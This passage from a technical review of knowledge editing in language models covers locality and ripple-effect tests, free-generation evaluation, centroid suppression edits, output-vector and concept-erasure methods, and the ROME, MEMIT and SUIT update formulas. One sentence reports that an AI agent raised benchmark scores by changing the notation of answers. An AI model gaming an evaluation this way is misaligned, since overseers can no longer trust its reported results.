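Researchers have not settled on one definition of locality. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) keeps the comparison between old and new answers for CounterFact. *KLOD* (2026) counts how many predicted tokens match those of the unedited model, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) defines locality as an unchanged probability for the original answer.

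A stricter specificity test puts the edited statement in front of the prompt. In the Eiffel Tower example, the prompt would state that the tower is in Rome, then begin a sentence about the Louvre for the model to complete. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) built a version of CounterFact this way. This test can reveal edits that affect unrelated answers only when the edited subject appears nearby, which isolated prompts would miss. But mentioning Rome could also make an unedited model more likely to answer Rome, so the test needs the unedited model's answers to the same prompts as a baseline.

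KL divergence on unrelated text covers every token in the vocabulary, but it treats improvements and damage alike. Averaging also hides rare failures. An average of 0.01 nats could mean a tiny change everywhere or a change of 1 nat in one place out of a hundred. With perplexity, gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others. If an edit raised the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 and changed nothing else, perplexity would rise by only 0.05 percent, even if that token was the answer to an important question.

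General benchmarks test whether a model can still do useful work. KLOD averages five of them, including school mathematics, translation and general knowledge. These benchmarks can detect broad damage but may not include questions about the facts near an edit. Scores can also rise for the wrong reason, as they did when Koltcov and colleagues' agent changed the notation of the answers.

Random edits of equal size also help separate the effect of an edit's direction from the effect of disturbing the weights at all. Koltcov and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a language model edited about 0.016 percent of another model's weights and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Without random edits for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the chosen direction. However, edits of equal size can disturb the model's activations by different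 amounts. An edit that triggers on a dominant input direction changes a layer's output much more than an equally large edit with a random trigger, so finding that a random edit does little harm does not show that the targeted edit is safe.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Many tests of editing use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it predicts each next one. A model that would have started with the wrong word can still score well on the rest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models write their answers freely and had another language model judge them. They used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, editing one fact at a time. The average success rate was 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent under the usual evaluation.

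Most of the gap came from where the evaluation ends the answer. The usual evaluation cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, so whatever the model generates next isn't scored. In one example, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Yang and colleagues tested this effect on Llama-3-8B, using free generation in both conditions and no instructions before the question. ROME succeeded on 95.4 percent of edits when they cut the answer to the correct length and on 47.8 percent when they let the model generate until it stopped on its own. Adding ordinary task instructions, which help the model stop, raised the second figure to 55.6 percent.

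Free generation can also reveal more damage to unrelated answers than the usual evaluation does. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-2-7b-chat by a form of fine-tuning, locality was 42.0 percent under the usual evaluation and 7.2 percent under free generation. For single edits, Yang and colleagues found good locality under both methods.

More recent evaluations have adopted only part of this approach. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate freely but fixes the output to the length of the target answer, and KLOD still uses teacher forcing. Both can therefore miss errors that appear after a correct answer.

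### Answers that ought to change

An editing method that does nothing has perfect locality. In Yang and colleagues' test, GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved every unrelated answer through 1,000 edits, but the model gave the new answers only about 2 percent of the time when it generated text freely.

A successful edit should also change the facts that depend on the edited one. If Lionel Messi moves to another team, he also plays in another league and may live in another country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and built a benchmark with six kinds of test. In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

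| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
| Composition through the new answer | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Composition through the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Alias | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
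| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the prompts used to make them, and only test questions that relied on facts the model already knew. ROME, MEMIT and MEND (a method that trains a second network to produce the edits) usually passed the alias test but did poorly on most of the other tests. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5 percent of the logical questions and about 38 percent of each kind of composition question.

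ROME also scored only 37.6 percent on other relations, where the right answer was the model's answer from before the edit. The standard specificity test cannot detect this failure because it doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject. After an edit about the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model can still correctly place the Louvre in Paris but get other facts about the Eiffel Tower wrong.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2. The old answer had survived in 27 percent of them, the model avoided answering in 31 percent, and it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 42 percent. In most failures, then, the edit had changed the model's output in an unwanted way. Leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact beat ROME by an average of 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model could therefore work out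 many of the new fact's consequences when the prompt stated the fact, but much less often after an edit to its weights.

Some unwanted changes may occur because the model represents facts as similar when people would not expect it to. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. In the small matrix example, a rank-one edit changes the outputs for two facts with similar input vectors, whether or not one logically follows from the other. *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes work that tries to suppress harmful ripple effects from work that tries to encourage logical ones. A method that only penalises change may suppress the logical effects along with the harmful ones.

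A complete evaluation would therefore need to list both the answers that should change and those that should not. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to make such lists automatically. Their benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edit and does not check, for instance, whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

Invented facts, which make up CounterFact and much of the ripple benchmark, are harder still. If Rome were in France, the Colosseum would be too, but it is not obvious whether people in Rome would speak French. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, a model could reasonably keep or drop the fact that the tower was built for a world's fair in Paris. An edit that only suppresses an answer supplies no new fact from which to work out what else should change.

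## Suppressing chosen predictions through the write matrices

Training barely turns the write matrices towards the directions that move the logits most, but someone editing a model can choose such a direction. Ruscio and Thompson do this to make a model less likely to output chosen words. Their centroid edit takes its direction from the unembedding, so it needs no gradients or training examples.

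### From token rows to a weight change

The edit has three steps:

1. Take the unembedding row of each target token and scale it to length 1, so that tokens with long rows do not dominate.
2. Average the scaled rows and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Replace every attention output matrix and every MLP output matrix W with W − αu(uᵀW).

The third step repeats the earlier output-side edit in every layer. With α = 1, the matrices can no longer write anything along u, and with α = 0.5, they write half as much.

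Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the targets are Paris, with row (3, 0), and Rome, with row (0.7, 2.4). Scaled to length 1, these rows are (1, 0) and (0.28, 0.96). Their sum, (1.28, 0.96), has length 1.6, so u = (0.8, 0.6). For some input, a write matrix adds (10, 5) to the stream. The dot product of (10, 5) with u is 11. With α = 0.5, the edit subtracts 5.5u, or (4.4, 3.3), so the matrix now adds (5.6, 1.7).

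| Token | Unembedding row | Contribution to its logit before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (target) | (3, 0) | 30 | 16.8 |
| Rome (target) | (0.7, 2.4) | 19 | 8.0 |
| Oslo | (3, −4) | 10 | 10 |
| city | (1, 1) | 15 | 7.3 |

"Oslo" keeps its contribution because its row is perpendicular to u. The word "city" is not a target, but it loses about half its contribution because its row points in nearly the same direction as u.

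Unlike a ROME edit, the centroid edit has no chosen trigger. It makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" but also after "The Louvre is in", where the standard specificity test requires the model to keep predicting "Paris". It is therefore better suited to suppressing a word everywhere than to changing one fact.

The edit weakens contributions against a target as well as those in its favour. Oskin split the logits of predicted tokens into the contributions of single MLP units and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution. Halving every contribution, for and against, would halve the net if the activations stayed the same, but in practice the altered residual stream changes the activations in later layers.

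### Results on released models

Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit with α = 0.5 to two base models and eight aligned ones. The targets were capitals, continents and chemical elements, and the prompts came from Wikipedia text. Every model was tested on 1,778 prompts except Mistral-7B, which was tested on 964. The table shows the average change for the targets, the change for held-out continuations that the edit did not target, and the change in perplexity on text unrelated to the targets.

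| Model | Target probability | Target (nats) | Held-out continuation (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.51 → 0.06 | −3.01 | −1.70 | +5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.56 → 0.13 | −2.13 | −0.98 | +5% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.57 → 0.04 | −3.43 | −1.10 | +1% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 0.67 → 0.17 | −2.67 | −0.30 | +1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 0.71 → 0.25 | −1.94 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 0.42 → 0.14 | −2.29 | −1.23 | +8% |
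| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 0.40 → 0.07 | −2.81 | −0.67 | +11% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 0.73 → 0.48 | −0.92 | +0.20 | 0% |

In two other aligned models, the targets' average log-probability fell by 2.51 nats (Llama-3.2-3B DPO) and 0.03 nats (OLMo-2-7B DPO). The fall was between 1.94 and 2.81 nats in six of the eight aligned models. A fall of 1.94 nats divides a probability by 7, and the largest fall, 3.43 nats, divides it by 31. The average probability in the model with the largest fall dropped by a smaller factor, about 14, because averaging logarithms gives more weight to the prompts with the steepest falls. The edit makes the targets much less likely but still possible, and their average probability in Tulu was still 0.25.

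The aligned Llama models lost less than their base versions. In their May version, Ruscio and Thompson link this to alignment concentrating less of its structure in the write matrices. Part of the difference may come from confidence, since lowering a logit by a given amount reduces the log-probability of a confident prediction less. Lowering a logit by 4 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.02, a loss of 3.3 nats, but it reduces a probability of 0.99 only to 0.64, a loss of 0.4 nats. The aligned models started out more confident, but in Llama-3.2-3B the average confidence was 0.51 for the base model and 0.56 for the aligned one, too close to explain the whole gap.

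Perplexity on unrelated text rose by at most 11 percent. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, it rose by only 5 percent, but the probability of the held-out continuations fell by a factor of about 5.5. Much of the damage was evidently close to the targets, where a general perplexity test would not detect it.

The May version also reports that the edit worked about equally well on direct and indirect prompts, and presents this as evidence that the edit suppresses a concept rather than particular wordings. But both kinds of prompt have the same target token, and the edit has no trigger, so an edit that only lowered the scores of the listed tokens would also work about equally well on both. A better test would measure the effect on related words outside the average, such as "Parisian" after an edit against "Paris".

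### Inside and outside the prediction subspace

To check that the direction matters, Ruscio and Thompson repeated the edits on released models with random directions and with random mixtures of the unembedding's 50 weakest singular directions. These edits changed the targets by no more than 0.02 nats on average. However, they matched the original edits in α but not in size. An edit's size is α‖uᵀW‖, which depends on how strongly the matrix already writes along u. If the matrix writes three times as strongly along the centroid as along a random direction, the random edit needs an α of 1.5 instead of 0.5 to match the size of the centroid edit. With an α of 1.5, the edit reverses what the matrix writes along that direction instead of halving it.

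They matched the sizes in a second experiment on Pythia-410M, using the warmed-up checkpoint and the three short training branches described earlier. They tested 60 prompts covering 30 targets and drew eight random directions of each type. They measured damage to retention as the perplexity ratio on 16 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, none of which contained a target token.

About 48 percent of the centroid's squared length lay in the prediction subspace, compared with the 4.9 percent expected by chance, so the direction has an RSF of nearly 10. Ruscio and Thompson split the centroid into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, scaled each to length 1, and ran a separate edit with each. The ranges below cover the four checkpoints at α = 0.5.

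| Direction | Change in targets (nats) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full centroid | −3.78 to −4.06 | 1.31–1.65 |
| Inside part | −3.00 to −3.63 | 1.93–3.03 |
| Outside part | −1.33 to −1.54 | 1.001–1.003 |
| Random | −0.02 to −0.03 | 1.002–1.005 |
| Random, inside the subspace | −0.02 to +0.01 | 1.005–1.019 |
| Random, 50 weakest directions | −0.04 to −0.15 | 1.022–1.045 |

The inside part suppressed the targets more than the outside part did, but it doubled or tripled perplexity. The outside part divided the targets' probability by about four without measurably raising perplexity. A gentler edit alone does not explain this result, because the full centroid at α = 0.25 lowered the targets' log-probability by 1.62 to 1.73 nats, only slightly more than the outside part at α = 0.5, but raised perplexity by 7 to 17 percent.

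It may seem odd that the full centroid did less harm than one of its parts. The reason is the rescaling. If p is the inside direction and q the outside one, then u is about 0.69p + 0.72q, and

uuᵀ ≈ 0.48 ppᵀ + 0.52 qqᵀ + 0.50 (pqᵀ + qpᵀ)

The full edit therefore contains the inside edit at only 48 percent of its strength and the outside edit at 52 percent. The last term mixes the two. For example, it subtracts along p in proportion to what the matrix writes along q.

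These results help explain how training can change a model's predictions while its write updates barely favour the prediction subspace. The outside part has an RSF of 0 in that subspace, but an edit along it removes about three-quarters of a target's probability. Such an edit can use the other 974 dimensions of the stream, including the weakest, which Xu found to matter more for predictions than one would expect from their small singular values.

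Editing random directions inside the prediction subspace raised perplexity by at most 1.9 percent, even when the weight change was as large as the full centroid edit. The harm must therefore come from something more specific about the part of the centroid edit that lies inside the subspace. Averaging the rows may keep what the targets have in common, much of which they also share with other words. This would fit Cancedda's finding that the largest singular direction in Llama 2 largely tracks token frequency, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

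Edit size may confound the comparison between the inside and outside parts. Ruscio and Thompson matched the random edits to the size of the full centroid edit, but they report no such matching for the two parts. Pythia-410M's write matrices write somewhat more strongly inside the prediction subspace than expected by chance, so the inside edit may be larger. An experiment with equal weight changes would show how much of the extra suppression and damage is due to size.

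The retention test is also narrow. It covers about 2,000 tokens and excludes the targets, so it cannot detect damage to their ordinary uses. This matters for words with several meanings, such as "lead", one of the chemical elements in the Mistral experiments. An edit meant to suppress the metal would presumably also suppress the verb.

All four checkpoints come from one small model, so their agreement is weak evidence of how another model would behave. The full centroid also raised perplexity far more in Pythia-410M than in the larger models, where it rose by at most 11 percent. The comparison is rough because the prompts and texts differed, but it suggests that an outside-only edit may have much less damage to avoid in larger models.

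### Where the edit fails

Mistral's tokenizer partly explains its weak response. The centroid method needs single-token targets because it uses only the first token of any word that is split into several. Many other words may begin with that token, so its row represents the intended target poorly. In a check of 32 targets across several tokenizers, the Llama, Tulu and Qwen tokenizers encoded all 32 as single tokens, while Mistral's did so for only 19.

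Ruscio and Thompson therefore tested Mistral only on single-token targets, but the average fall was still just 0.92 nats. When they built a separate direction for each target, the falls ranged from 1.53 nats for Dublin to 5.39 for tin, with an average of 2.85. The edit can therefore work in Mistral, but aiming at one token is easier than aiming at an average of many, so the per-target test does not fully explain the weak result. The DPO and ORPO versions of Mistral barely responded.

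OLMo-2-7B DPO is harder to explain. Its targets fell by only 0.03 nats on the same 1,778 prompts as the other models. Ruscio and Thompson looked for a cause in alignment's changes to the unembedding. If these changes are spread across many directions, the unembedding's rows might no longer match the directions the model uses to suppress a word. They measured this spread with the stable rank of the change.

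Models with a low stable rank responded strongly, but stable rank does not distinguish OLMo from Tulu. Measured against their base models, the two DPO versions have similar stable ranks, 15.4 for OLMo and 12.1 for Tulu. For the DPO stage alone, Tulu's is higher, at 163.6 against OLMo's 78.1, yet Tulu's targets fell by 1.94 nats.

The architecture is another possible cause. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each attention and MLP block, and rescales its coordinates, before adding it to the stream. Removing u from a write matrix may therefore not remove u from what reaches the stream. If this were the cause, the edit should fail on the SFT version too. One of Ruscio and Thompson's tables lists a fall of 2.65 nats for that version, but this is also the figure for Tulu's SFT model and may be a copying error. Rerunning the edit on OLMo's base and SFT versions would be an easy test.

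A more general weakness is that the edit uses the same direction in every layer. Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer of a 12-layer model keeps about a tenth of its direction at the unembedding, compared with up to eight-tenths for one written in the last third. Most of the suppression probably comes from the late layers, while edits to early layers may disturb the model for little benefit.

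*UNBIND* (2026) changes a code model's hidden state during generation instead of its weights. It finds the direction of the change from gradients of the target token's loss, which take the later layers into account, unlike an unembedding row. The direction that best detects a target-related state is a poor substitute, because moving against it can lower the detector's score without making the target less likely.

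### Editing single MLP units

Other methods also use vocabulary directions but change the output vectors of only a few MLP units, so the edit has no effect on inputs that leave those units inactive. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022) showed that the tokens an output vector promotes often share a recognisable theme. They used this to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half.

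Editing a few units is an older idea. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the units behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. They raised each unit's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They kept the units that scored highly on most prompts for the same fact, which left about four units per fact.

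Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent for units chosen only because they were highly active. This is good evidence that the units contribute to the answer, but the drop is only about a third of a nat in log probability. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, also shared 1.2 units on average. To rewrite a fact, the method adds scaled token embeddings to the units' output vectors, as Meng and colleagues describe.

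Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use a more exact form of this approach to stop a model from reproducing passages of text. Their method finds units that contribute to the next token of the passage, then changes each unit's output vector v. Ideally, the change would alter the target token's score and no other. This is generally impossible, because the vocabulary is much larger than the stream, so they use the least-squares approximation

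Δv = δ(EᵀE)⁻¹w

where δ is the requested change in score, E is the unembedding after subtracting its average row, and w is the target's row. Along a singular direction with singular value s, the formula divides w by s². If w has equal components along two directions with singular values 3 and 1, the components of Δv are in the ratio 1 to 9, and only 1.2 percent of its squared length lies along the stronger direction. The formula therefore moves the edit away from the prediction subspace, much as keeping only the outside part of the centroid does.

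The drawback is that the edit achieves only a fraction c of the requested change. Hakimi and colleagues request a contribution 20 times as large as the original and opposite in sign, so an original contribution of 1 becomes 1 − 21c, which is close to zero at c = 0.05 and −3.2 at c = 0.2. In tests with one edited position per passage, the model could still produce all 28 passages whose typical c was below 0.05, but only 43 percent of those whose typical c was 0.2 or more.

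Their full method edits several positions in a passage, choosing those with the most expected suppression relative to the size of the weight change. They tested it on 634 passages that OLMo-7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, reproduced closely from a prompt. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 outputs came close to it.

| Method | Vector updates per passage | Recoverable | Other uses of the same tokens damaged |
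|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24% | 19% |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2% | 53% |
| REVS | 376 | 32% | 4% |

REVS is an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts output vectors until the target token drops to a chosen rank. The last column shows how often an edit spoiled a correct prediction of the same token in an unrelated text. In one severe case, the unedited model gave "de" a probability of 0.93 after the law-firm name "Mishcon", and an edit aimed at a different passage lowered the log-probability of "de" there by 57 nats. But average scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.6 points. A retention test without the target tokens, like the one for Pythia-410M, would not detect such damage.

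Both the choice of unit and the direction of the change mattered. With up to five updates, applying the same rule to random units left every passage recoverable. Setting the chosen units' output vectors to zero left 72 percent of passages recoverable. About 90 percent of the method's edits were in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, which fits Oskin's finding that writes in later layers keep more of their direction.

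The advantage over REVS did not hold in three other models. In Llama-2-7B, for example, 58 percent of passages remained recoverable after up to five updates with Hakimi and colleagues' method, compared with 14 percent for REVS. But REVS more than doubled perplexity, while their method left it almost unchanged. The effects of small edits can also accumulate. After 100 passages were edited in a row in OLMo-7B, with up to five updates each, perplexity had risen from 16.6 to between 18.1 and 124.2, depending on the order of the edits. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that their edits make the model less likely to reproduce the passages, not that they remove the underlying information.

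### Using the vocabulary to choose features

One unit can contribute to several unrelated predictions, so editing even a single output vector may change predictions other than the intended one. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that editing finer features erased private information better than editing whole units. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) uses this idea to erase whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or baseball, with a method called PISCES.

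PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many features, most of them inactive. It applies the unembedding to each feature and keeps those whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens clearly belong to the target concept. These features are then checked by hand. PISCES finds the MLP output vectors in which they are strong, makes the features negative, and converts the result back into ordinary weights. The direction of the edit therefore comes from the autoencoder, although the vocabulary helps to choose the features.

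Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models and measured accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. In Gemma-2-2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on the erased concept to 14 percent and kept 84 percent on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. MEMIT reduced accuracy on the concept to 16 percent but kept only 38 percent on similar topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the differences between PISCES and RMU, a fine-tuning method, were within the margins of error. PISCES scored 7.7 percent on the concept and 87.6 percent on similar topics, while RMU scored 8.3 and 86.7 percent.

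PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. It worked best for concepts such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well for uranium, which lacked precise features. Each conversion back into weights also adds a small error, and removing concepts that required more features tended to damage the model's general knowledge more. Reading features through the unembedding is less reliable in early layers, so PISCES may miss relevant features in those layers.

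## Inserting facts with a key and a value

The centroid edit makes a word less likely after every prompt. Inserting a fact requires a more selective edit, because the model should answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is and still answer "Paris" when asked where the Louvre is. An editor therefore has to choose both vectors of a rank-one change uvᵀ, with v picking out the subject and u supplying the new answer. ROME does this for one MLP output matrix, and many later methods modify its formula.

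### The ROME update

ROME computes the key k by placing several different texts before the subject's name and averaging the vectors that enter the matrix at the name's last token. It uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".

The edited matrix must return the value for this key and should keep its old outputs for other keys. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) presents this as constrained least squares. Let W be the matrix, M the weight change, r the value minus the current output Wk, and K₀ a matrix whose columns are keys from ordinary text. The problem is to

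minimise ‖MK₀‖² subject to Mk = r

With C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the quantity to minimise is tr(MCMᵀ). Adding a vector y of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives MC = ykᵀ, so M = y(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint then requires y = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the update is

M = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

ROME's change has rank one because that is the least disturbing way to meet a single constraint, not because the method assumes it. Its u is r, and its v is C⁻¹k, scaled to produce exactly the requested change at the edited key. Editing papers call C the key covariance, although they do not subtract the mean. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the directions that are common in ordinary keys and enlarges the rare ones, so the trigger consists mostly of what is unusual about the subject.

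The quantity that ROME minimises is a special case of the estimate by Xiao and colleagues, with K_in equal to C and K_out equal to the identity matrix. ROME therefore accounts for which inputs are common, but treats disturbances in all output directions as equally harmful.

MEND (Mitchell et al., 2021) had already used the rank-one structure of gradients. It trains small networks to turn each token's upstream gradient and activation into a better pair of vectors for the update. An ordinary gradient step uses the activation itself as the key, without correcting for directions that many inputs share.

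ROME's key identifies the subject but doesn't depend on the words after it, because a transformer processes text from left to right. The key is therefore the same in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was built by", and the edit adds the same r to both. This may help explain why Cohen and colleagues found that ROME so often changed other facts about the edited subject. The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the reverse statement, so changing both takes two edits.

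### How an edit leaks to another subject

For any other key x, the ROME update adds r multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This ratio is the edit's leakage, which is 1 for the edited key and ideally 0 for every other key. Suppose three Paris landmarks have the keys (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), which share a large first entry. The matrix returns (10, 0) for all three, where the first number pushes towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the output for its key, (3, 1), must become (0, 10), so r = (−10, 10).

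Without the covariance term, the trigger is the key divided by its squared length, or (0.3, 0.1). Its dot product with the Louvre's key is 0.8, so the Louvre receives 80 percent of the change and the model places it in Rome too. If the average squared entry in ordinary text is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two entries are uncorrelated, then C⁻¹k is (1/3, 1) and the scaled trigger is (1/6, 1/2).

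| Subject | Key | Output before | After, without covariance | After, with covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (3, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Louvre | (3, −1) | (10, 0) | (2, 8) | (10, 0) |
| Notre-Dame | (3, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 9) | (5, 5) |

The covariance term protects the Louvre completely and Notre-Dame only in part. Real models have far more subjects than a key has entries, so no trigger can be perpendicular to all the other keys. ROME can only make the leakage small on average over the text used to compute C.

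This protection requires a larger weight change and makes the edit more sensitive to small changes in the key. The squared size of the weight change is 2.8 times as large as without the covariance term, because the edit relies on a direction in which the key has only a small component. If a rewording of the question moved the Eiffel Tower's key from (3, 1) to (3, 0.8), the edit would produce 98 percent of the intended change without the covariance term but only 90 percent with it.

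### Many facts at once

Adding separately computed edits together causes another kind of leakage. If an editor computed changes for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre without the covariance term and added them, each landmark would receive its own change plus 80 percent of the other's. MEMIT avoids this by solving for all the edits together. It also replaces ROME's exact constraint with a penalty for missing the target, because thousands of exact constraints could conflict or damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. With the edited keys as the columns of K and the requested changes as the columns of R, it minimises

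‖MK − R‖² + λ tr(MCMᵀ)

where C is now an average over ordinary keys and λ sets how strongly to protect them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

M = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The KKᵀ term accounts for the overlap between edited keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives a batch method that keeps the exact constraints and reduces to ROME when there is only one fact.

For one fact, MEMIT's formula gives the ROME update multiplied by s/(λ + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the landmark example s is 2, so with λ = 1 the edit makes two-thirds of the requested change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, sets λ to 15,000 for GPT-J. The average of s over the text used to compute C equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. An edit to one layer would therefore make about half the requested change for a typical key.

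MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the change needed in the residual stream after the last of these layers, then updates the layers from first to last (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). The first layer's update is meant to produce one-sixth of that change, the next one-fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last is meant to produce all that remains. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, finding the target vectors took 6.5 hours and computing the weight changes took 0.9 hours.

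### Removing the shared part of a key

An editor can also remove common directions from the key instead of shrinking them. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) collected keys for 10,000 entities and found the leading directions that together hold 40 percent of the keys' squared length in Llama 3, or 60 percent in GPT-J and Qwen2.5. They treat these directions as shared across entities and subtract them from the key before computing the edit.

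SUIT also restricts the value. It uses two directions in the residual stream, one tied to the new answer and one to the old, and swaps the stream's components along them. If the components are 2 along the first direction and 7 along the second, the edit changes them to 7 and 2. Gradient descent optimizes the two directions to make the new answer likely, with a penalty if they point the same way.

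Park and colleagues then use the update formula of AlphaEdit, a method that restricts edits to input directions that existing knowledge barely uses. They tested SUIT on 1,000 CounterFact facts that each model already knew, editing them one at a time or in batches of 100, with the edits accumulating in the model. Specificity is the percentage of a model's originally correct answers about neighbouring subjects that stayed correct after all the edits, so an unedited model would score 100.

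| Model | MEMIT, batches of 100 | AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | SUIT, batches of 100 | AlphaEdit, one at a time | SUIT, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2 | 31.0 | 74.2 | 16.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-J | 35.8 | 49.0 | 67.7 | 48.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.1 | 72.0 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT both inserted more than 96 percent of the facts in every setting, so SUIT did not gain specificity by making weaker edits. MEMIT's specificity fell to zero when it edited one fact at a time. Park and colleagues chose the share of the key to remove using the same benchmark, which favours SUIT somewhat, but its specificity is much higher than AlphaEdit's in all three models.

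Most of the gain in specificity comes from the key. In Llama 3, restricting only the key raised specificity from AlphaEdit's 31.0 percent to 74.7, while restricting only the value raised it to 44.6. Restricting only the key lowered the paraphrase score from AlphaEdit's 88.7 percent to 77.9, but restricting the value as well raised it to 90.3.

Park and colleagues also calculated how much of the edit's effect on prompts about neighbouring subjects came from the shared part of the key. The share was 68 percent for MEMIT, 81 percent for AlphaEdit and 2 percent for SUIT. Much of the leakage in MEMIT and AlphaEdit therefore seems to arise as in the landmark example, where it comes from the large first entry that all the keys share.

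The evidence for the two value directions is weaker. They accounted for 24 percent of the squared length of an ordinary, unrestricted change to the stream. Adding only that part gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, but adding only the remaining 76 percent still gave it 0.59. The two directions have more effect for their size, but many other directions can insert the answer nearly as well.

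SUIT still loses about a quarter to a third of the neighbouring answers. This loss would barely show on a general benchmark, since Llama 3's average over six tasks fell only from 63.4 to 63.0. A stricter test on another dataset, zsRE, checked whether the first four tokens of Llama 3's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. They did in 39.8 percent of cases with SUIT and 18.3 percent with AlphaEdit.

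### Does the covariance term help or hurt?

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the covariance term does more harm than good. They studied several edits to one subject, such as new answers for both the chief executive and the headquarters of Apple. These edits have nearly the same key, so existing methods search for a single value that serves all of them. Models edited this way could complete the statements used for editing but often failed when a question or instruction involved the same facts.

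Liu and colleagues explain this with two distances, measured on 200 cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tolerance is how much random noise they can add to the value before the model's answers become unreliable. It averaged 92.9 for single facts but 23.3 when one value was used for several facts. The deviation is how far the edit's output moves when the wording changes. The keys for different wordings were similar, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, but the inverse covariance amplified the remaining differences, as in the example with the key (3, 0.8). The deviation averaged 26.1 with the covariance term, slightly more than the tolerance of 23.3, and 17.4 with an identity matrix in its place.

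Their method, RoSE, therefore uses the identity matrix and averages the gradients from several phrasings when it searches for the value. They argue that this preserves locality because the keys of different subjects are already nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.04.

For single facts, the covariance term alone probably would not make ordinary edits fail, because a deviation of 26.1 would be far below the tolerance of 92.9. Making one value satisfy several facts cuts the tolerance by a factor of four, while the covariance term raises the deviation by half. Comparing the deviation with the tolerance is only approximate, since the tolerance comes from noise in random directions and a change of wording moves the output in a particular direction.

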